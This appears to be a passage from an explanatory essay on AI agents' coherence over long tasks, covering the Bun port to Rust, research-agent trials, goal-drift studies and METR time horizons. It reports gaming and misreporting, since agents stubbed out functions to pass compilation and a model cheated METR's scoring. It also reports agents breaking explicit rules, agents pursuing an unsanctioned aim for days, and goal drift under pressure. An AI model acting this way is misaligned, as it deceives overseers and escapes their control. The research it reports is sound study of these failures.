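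The third project was to translate Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents wrote, reviewed and fixed code, translated it in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

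Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out when the program should release each piece of memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, agents began using commands that disturbed each other's unfinished work in the shared files, so he had Claude ban those commands in the workflow. For most of the 11 days, he read the output for problems and had Claude change the process when he found one.

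The new version passed Bun's whole test suite before Sumner merged it. He says it broke 19 things that used to work, all of which the team has since fixed, and that it fixes 128 old bugs. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it already runs on the Rust version, as Sumner had said. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, but his employer sells the model.

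| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Bun in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | About 1 million lines |
| Duration | Close to a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Agents at once | Hundreds | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Cost of the model | Trillions of tokens across all of Cursor's experiments | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Human contribution | Designing the roles and prompts | Writing the harness and improving the tests | Planning, then monitoring for most of the run |
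| Known defects | Faults in displaying pages | Inefficient output, reliance on GCC for some steps | 19 regressions, since fixed |

### Why an existing program or test suite holds a project together

An agent translating one Bun file didn't need to remember what the project was for, because the old file showed what the new one had to do and the guide explained how to write it. The test suite later showed whether the new file worked. The suite has about 60,000 tests, with more than a million checks in total. It was written in a different language from Bun's code, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions.

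The errors also served as a list of tasks. When the agents first put the translated parts together, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted by file and shared out. Later it did the same with failing tests, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Even if an agent forgot everything at the end of a session, the next one could run the tests to see what remained and whether anything they covered had been damaged. The work was therefore similar to MAKER's solution of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which each agent had a small job with a checkable answer.

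A good list of tasks may also explain why Carlini succeeded with an arrangement much like the one that failed at Cursor. His agents had equal status, claimed tasks with locks and had no planner. But they began with hundreds of separate failing tests, so each could choose one, whereas Cursor's agents had to work out what a browser needed next. The two teams also differed in size and in the models they used, so this comparison is only suggestive.

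Carlini's method stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by writing a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and the test could narrow it down by moving some of them back to GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

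Tests keep a project on course only if they measure the right thing. Carlini warns that if the check isn't nearly perfect, the agents will solve the wrong problem. In the Bun project, agents told to make all the code compile replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors but also the functionality. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

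One of the 19 regressions is a small example of lost coherence that the tests missed. While translating the code that stores long filenames, an agent set a limit to 64 instead of the original 2,048. It added a comment saying that this was a temporary value until a later phase supplied the real one, but no later phase did. Bun could then store about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some users' projects exceeded the limit. Two agents had reviewed every file, but presumably no test used that many filenames, so the reminder was written down and not acted on, like Luna's attendance policy.

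### Research questions with no ready test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a long project without such tests. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or in their training data. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain type of model is built to handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

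These agents had most of what the software harnesses provided. They could keep a research log, delegate work to helpers and see how much time and money remained. They could also get criticism from a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI review tools.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers, though people stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the research failed, and the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They found the literature reviews impressive and thought the agents' first ideas were similar to their own.

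Some of the failures were losses of coherence. The agent working on personas planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. When the first method gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though the instructions encouraged them to use it.

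Other failures came from poor judgement. The agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in the self-reviews and raised many of the problems the human reviewers later raised. But the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they needed to rethink the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues say the AI reviews listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. In the Bun project, the agent only had to make a failing test pass, so it didn't have this problem.

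The study is small. The reviewers, who had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been biased. Few people could write a publishable paper in six days either, although most would probably have used the remaining money before submitting one they expected reviewers to reject. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, and nearly all the same failures occurred, which makes it less likely that the first harness caused them. The coauthors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become stuck on their first approach.

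*Into the Unknown* (2026) explains why work of this kind is hard to grade. Most tests of research agents compare the result with an "anchor", such as a published finding, which exists because a person has already done the work. Without an anchor, somebody has to judge the research directly, and a paper can look sound even if the agent never ran the experiments as described. Bun's old code and tests were an anchor in this sense, and so was GCC.

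Everyday research at AI companies falls between these cases, because a researcher sets the task and can correct the agent along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also says that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output.

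That figure doesn't measure how often agents lost track, because an intervention might correct a mistake, supply a missing fact or pass on a change of plan, and OpenAI doesn't separate these. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify the outcomes, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The figure does show that agents had help with many of their successes.

### Who keeps the project on course

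As supporters of today's models can point out, some of the coherence comes from the model, since better models do better on the same kind of project. Carlini has given the compiler task to every generation of Claude 4 models. The early ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. Lin found that GPT-5.2 kept its focus over long runs, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

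The harness also matters, since Cursor's system of planners and workers succeeded where a single agent and a team of equals had failed. Chen and colleagues say that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and that the harness often limits task length. But they say that measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute is an open problem. Lin thinks the wording of the prompts matters more than the model or the harness.

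The test writers' contribution is the hardest to estimate because nobody has removed it while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this with Bun by giving the agents the old code and the same harness but hiding the test suite until the end. If most of the tests then passed, the model and the harness would deserve more of the credit. The contrast between Bun and the two research projects suggests that the tests deserve more, but research is harder than translation and the projects used different models.

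Relying on tests doesn't by itself count against an agent, since human engineers do it too. The tests are like the diary in the comparison with amnesia, but in these projects a person usually noticed when the tests had stopped working. Carlini saw that his agents were all stuck on the same bug and wrote the test that got them working on different bugs. Sumner saw the empty functions and changed the rules for reviewers. Noticing such problems is part of keeping a project on course, so some of the coherence in each project came from the person overseeing it.

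Agents already do part of this work. Claude wrote Bun's workflows at Sumner's request, and Cursor's planners created the tasks for the browser. But making a plan is easier than keeping to it. The agent comparing three research methods wrote its own plan to spend at least 36 hours on the task, then abandoned it after five hours.

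## Whether agents lose their goal or lose track of the facts

The research agent that stopped exploring after five hours broke its own plan, but it was still trying to answer the question Kirgis and colleagues had set. People who think lost coherence rules out general intelligence usually talk about pursuing a goal, but a run can go badly wrong while the goal stays the same. The agent may be mistaken about its situation, or it may act in ways that no goal would explain.

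An agent organising the flood conference has lost its goal if it starts planning a meeting on insurance economics instead. It has a false belief if it still has the right goal but sells 200 tickets for a hall that holds 120. Its behaviour is erratic if it books the hall, cancels an hour later and books it again without learning anything new.

Losing the goal bears most directly on the constitutive version of the argument, which makes goal pursuit part of the meaning of general intelligence. Even then the reason matters, because a sensible person may change goals after hearing a good argument. A false belief doesn't bear on the constitutive version, since the agent is still pursuing its goal. It supports the evidential version if the agent could have checked the facts and didn't, like the Vending-Bench agent that wrongly thought its delivery had arrived. Erratic action looks worse than either,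 because an observer can't tell what the agent is trying to do. But an agent that acts erratically on one attempt may do the same job well on another, which suggests that it has the ability and uses it unreliably.

Losing track of the facts can also cause an agent to lose its goal. The vending agent's mistake about the delivery led it to announce that the business was closing, and by then it had also given up its assigned job. Anyone who read only the end of that run would think the agent had failed because it lost its goal.

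### Pressure to change the goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal loss in isolation. Their agent manages investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its instructions are either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, one suited to each goal, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following. Each step is a trading quarter. The simulation supplies accurate stock data, so a false belief is unlikely to explain a wrong purchase.

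For 30 quarters the agent then receives messages that favour the other goal. Investors complain about the fund's direction, news articles praise its competitors, and colleagues distract it with unrelated technical questions. If the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, it also sees articles praising the change. None of the messages is a direct order to change its goal.

Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no such messages. If the agent put 80% of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum. They repeated each test with 20 random variations.

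The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models preferred the environmental goal or the messages for it were more persuasive.

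Two extra sentences, telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one completely, removed most of the drift. So the agents could hold a goal for 30 quarters. Without those sentences, they may have treated their instructions as leaving some discretion, as a human fund manager might when investors write in about polluted groundwater.

In a harder test, the agent first had to make money as a step towards its main goal of cutting emissions. It then had to notice for itself when the fund reached a certain size and return to the main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the money-making phase lasted only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks in any of 240 runs, even after a money-making phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

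Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote to the FBI about a $2 fee, kept an assigned goal through a long distraction in one simulation. In another, it misjudged a delivery and never recovered. The simulations differ in other ways, including how much history the agent could see, but the contrast suggests that holding a goal and keeping track of the facts are separate abilities.

Arike and colleagues also tested what causes drift. To see whether length alone was responsible, they replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's past actions with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies in the history. Agents seem to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, which would explain why a conference agent that has invited four economists invites a fifth.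 However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. With explicit instructions, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did not.

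The newer models did worse when they took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the instructions stated that the whole budget, including existing investments, had to serve the goal.

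The runs with a temporary goal show more clearly how an agent can know its goal and fail to follow it. In these runs, several models correctly put each new budget into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered existing investments, but it could equally be a failure to finish the task. New managers also often leave their predecessor's decisions in place, though few would after an explicit instruction to reverse them.

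This weakness matters for the harnesses that keep long software projects going, because each new session starts from the work of earlier ones. If a confused agent writes the summary or progress file, the next agent could become confused too, even if it is a better model.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 quarters without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Keeping the old goal is a failure to follow instructions, but it shows too much persistence rather than too little.

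Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where they told agents to treat insured patients before uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and the deaths of patients pushed the agents to treat the most serious cases first. Most models recovered well after taking over a run that had already drifted from the assigned goal, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. An agent that moved a dying uninsured patient ahead of insured ones would have been scored as drifting. A thoughtful person might refuse this goal, so perfect loyalty to an assigned goal is a doubtful sign of intelligence.

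### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

Erratic behaviour is the subject of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which asks whether models fail the same way each time they attempt a task. The researchers divide a model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

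"Incoherence" here means the share of the error due to variance. It ranges from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose three agents order lunches for 120 people, and each attempts the task many times:

| Agent | Lunches ordered | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 130 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
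| B | 110 half the time, 130 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 120 half the time, 140 half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

Agents A and B make errors of the same average size, but subtracting ten from every order would correct A's. Averaging B's orders would give the right number, though B can't do that once the caterer has delivered the first order.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this calculation to multiple-choice questions and to programming tasks, where they recorded which automatic tests the agent's code passed. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier and included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3.

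Models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half but considerably more incoherent. Giving models a larger allowance for reasoning improved accuracy and in most cases slightly reduced incoherence. Combining several attempts reduced it further, much as voting did in the Towers of Hanoi.

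The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were less consistent or about as consistent as those of smaller models. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps towards it. If agents worked the same way, their goals would be sounder than their execution. But the models in this experiment were far simpler than an agent running a shop.

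### What the measure leaves out

*The Hot Mess of AI* drew strong criticism online. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post from February 2026, objects that readers will take "incoherence" in its ordinary sense, although under the paper's definition a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed about the broken model. In the discussion of the post, another reply from the team said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that they had not studied whether errors within a single run are consistent. The team has since revised its summary.

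Long-run coherence, by contrast, concerns what happens within a single run, and an agent can have either kind of coherence without the other. The summary by Hägele and colleagues gives the example of an AI that means to operate a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. If it turned to French poetry in every run, its incoherence would be 0, though it had plainly lost its goal. Another agent might misread the hall's capacity differently in each run and then plan each conference consistently around the wrong figure. It would score high on incoherence without contradicting itself within any run.

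*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. Pass-or-fail tests give some reason for this kind of caution. If a model's code passes a test in 20% of attempts, the error is 0.8 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is 0.2. If a better model passes the same test in 90% of attempts, the error is 0.1, the variance is 0.09 and incoherence is 0.9. For a single test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model's incoherence can rise just because it passes more often.

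This could account for some reports of incoherence in capable models, but it explains the effect of length poorly. Longer programming tasks are usually harder, and lower pass rates should reduce incoherence, but Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with length. Their finding about length is stronger than the one about model size, and they describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent.

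Their finding seems to conflict with METR's repeated runs, in which GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. *The Hot Mess of AI* classes this kind of consistent failure as bias. Both results could be true if an agent fails the same task each time but makes different mistakes, because those differences would show up in a record of which tests the code passed but not in a single pass-or-fail result.

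Commenters in the same online discussion also debated whether coherence has to grow with ability. One argued that a system that couldn't stay coherent through a long chain of reasoning would be unable to solve new problems, however much it already knew. Another replied that Google can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is less coherent. Its parts work together less closely than they might, but it has many more of them. The two comments concern different kinds of incoherence. An agent that forgets the second step of a proof can't complete the fifth, while Google can keep operating with badly coordinated departments. Only the first kind is a strong objection to general intelligence.

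### How to tell the failures apart

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, proposes a way to find out what went wrong in a particular run. The investigator restarts the run from just before the bad decision and shows the agent the relevant information again. If the agent now acts well, it had the information earlier and lost sight of it. If it doesn't, the investigator encourages it to ask questions or look around before acting. If it then avoids the mistake, it had failed to seek out something it needed. The post attributes any remaining failures to badly set values. Its author expects lost information to be the most common cause in long runs, but reports no experiment.

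The method works for goals as well as facts. Andon Labs did something similar when it corrected its vending agents with a one-sentence reminder to make a profit. Some models in the investment test are a harder case because they already knew the right goal but didn't act on it, so they would learn nothing new from a reminder. Their failures don't show that they had bad values either, since they were buying the right stocks with their new money. The post needs at least one more category, for agents that know what to do but do only part of it.

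### Persistence in an aim nobody assigned

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents under test spent several days in July 2026 working together toward an unsanctioned aim. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents can't hold a goal over time. It doesn't refute the claim that they lose the goals people assign them, and may even support it.

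The agents persisted as a group, so any single agent may not have kept the aim for the whole period, just as no single session lasted through the two weeks of work on the C compiler. *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of the wrong goal, and the incident also fits poorly with that prediction. But one case can't refute a prediction about which kind of failure will be more common, and Hägele and colleagues allow for steady pursuit of badly chosen goals that training has rewarded.

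Whether the constitutive version counts against agents depends largely on whether the goal must be the assigned one. If general intelligence requires the ability to pursue some goal over time, the July incident is evidence that agents, at least when working together, have that ability. A critic could insist that only the assigned goal counts, but an employee who neglects the company's project for weeks to work on a private one would also fail that test, and most people would see this as disloyalty rather than a lack of intelligence.

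## What the growth in measured time horizons shows

One incident can show that a group of agents can pursue an aim for several days, but not whether agents in general are getting better at it. People who think they are usually cite METR's time horizons, which cover models released since 2019. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling, agents may soon stop making errors like the forgotten handbooks and misjudged deliveries. Whether this follows depends on what METR counts as a long task and how much coherence such a task requires.

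### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, a set of tests released in January 2026, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The measurement works like this:

1. METR hires skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
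2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finish it. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on estimates.
3. The model attempts each task several times in a harness. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at any task length.

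The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

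Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of 719 minutes, or 11 hours 59 minutes, and its published results imply a β of about 0.595. At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is 719 minutes. At 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.595 gives about 0.097, so the horizon is 719 × 0.097, or about 70 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β was close to 1, so its 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

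METR calculates a margin of error by resampling its own data many times. Each time, it draws task families, tasks and attempts at random, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

### From minutes to hours

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
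| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 4.9 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from METR's page in April.

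From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. METR puts the doubling time at 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, horizons grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

Some of this speed depends on which tasks METR includes. When it replaced its original 170 tasks with the current set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

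*METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the change, estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. This is presumably because a company can multiply a small budget several times over, but can't keep doing so once that budget is most of its spending.

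*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next large update, came out in November 2026 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

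These two results are evidence of a gap in ability, but not necessarily in coherence, since an agent could remember every instruction and still design a useless test. The results still matter because drift like that of the conference programme is hard to catch without judgement.

### What a twelve-hour task requires of an agent

In a January 2026 note, METR explains that a model's time horizon is the amount of continuous human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A twelve-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for twelve hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and revise it, and they look up less information.

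A model's measured time horizon can grow without the model becoming more coherent over many steps. Each extra step gives an agent another chance to drift or to build on a mistake. Suppose an early model needs forty rounds of debugging to finish a program, and a later model writes it correctly the first time. The later model could have a much longer horizon even if it would lose coherence just as easily over forty steps, because it no longer needs that many.

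METR also deliberately leaves out many of the tasks that critics have in mind. Each task in its set has to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each at the same time. By this rule, checking 300 conference registrations is a very short task done 300 times, so METR doesn't test whether an agent would lose its place halfway through.

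The vending machine task is an awkward case because its length comes mainly from its many steps, yet those steps can't be divided among 365 people who each simulate one day of the year at the same time. Each day's orders depend on what arrived the day before.

Still, some of METR's tasks do require coherence. Its example of a typical task lasting several hours is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. The new problem makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried, so an agent that repeated failed repairs or forgot what it had learned would do badly. Progress on such tasks is therefore some evidence of better coherence, at least over the number of steps the agents take.

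Another limit is that the tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin draws on a list that METR's researchers published of differences between the tasks and real work. Software scores every task, which leaves less room for judgement. The agents never deal with other agents, few tasks require them to make a limited resource last, and very few are "punishing". The agent in Vending-Bench, by contrast, had to negotiate with suppliers and make $500 last, and a bad order cost it money. Agents running real vending machines also faced customers who forged documents.

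Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that people doing paid work don't always know what needs doing, that their goals may change along the way, and that they may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

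This becomes more serious when extrapolating to very long tasks, because people usually do month-long projects together. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR concludes that the question has no right answer, because none of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person.

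### Success rates above 50%

Gary Marcus, who also co-wrote the reply to the *Nature* essay on human-level intelligence, says in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability. He adds that a graph about software can't show that a model does most of what people can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

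Time horizons at 80% success have grown too, though less evenly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. Claude Mythos Preview then reached 186 minutes at 80%, about twelve times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR regards the two trends as very similar and expects similar trends at higher success rates.

The 80% figures are weaker evidence than they look, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon. A model's estimated reliability on one-hour tasks can therefore fall because it has become better at thirty-hour ones.

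Horizons are even shorter at the success rates that businesses need. The same formula gives Opus 4.6 a 95% horizon of about 5 minutes and a 99% horizon of 19 seconds. Both figures come from a curve and have not been measured. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

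Marcus is right that nobody has shown how time horizons grow at 99% reliability, and METR agrees. But low reliability alone doesn't show that agents lose coherence. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest that many failures near its time horizon come from a lack of skill.

### How few tasks define the top of the scale

Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. METR now warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

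With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move a model's score. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR removed them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one where Opus 4.6 succeeded every time after Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is mainly noise from the small number of tasks.

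The task lengths are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks ranked longest are more likely to be overestimates, because a task can rank there either by being long or by having its length overestimated. Capping task lengths at eight hours cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a post that Lee quotes.

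Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR said the figures were not robust. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, but every task in the set takes less than four working days, so that estimate comes from extending the curve far beyond the data.

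A run in which the agent cheats is hard to interpret as evidence about coherence. An agent that works out how to fool the scoring software may understand its situation very well, but it has abandoned the task it was given. Counting the run as a success would credit the agent with sustained work it avoided, while counting it as a failure would inaccurately treat it like an agent that got confused.

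### Steady growth or faster growth

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared several curves for the growth of time horizons. An exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Doubling times have shortened since then, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown.

One reason for caution is that equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian used METR's results for 26 models to convert human time into difficulty for an AI system. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises more or less steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

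GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, was near the start of this easy stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, was past it, so some of the fast growth between them may reflect the tasks and not the models. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, when the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months. Even with Opus 4.6's lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes, it doubled about every 4.2 months, which is still faster than the old trend.

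METR can't yet tell from its measurements whether time horizons are doubling at a steady rate or at an ever faster one. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.3 months on one path, while on another the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Both paths complete four doublings in about 17 months, and until then their horizons stay within about 20% of each other. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so METR couldn't tell the paths apart. After 50 months, the horizon has grown about 3,000-fold on the steady path and become infinite on the other.

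This difference matters to anyone who thinks general intelligence requires an infinite horizon. In AI Futures' forecasting model, one number controls how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to METR's January note, changing that number moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

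AI companies have begun to report how often agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks, which are messier than METR's. After OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam concluded that the time horizon on this work had stayed flat. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools.

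Naam compared these with horizons he inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the whole factor of ten applied, the inferred horizons would still be three or four times longer.

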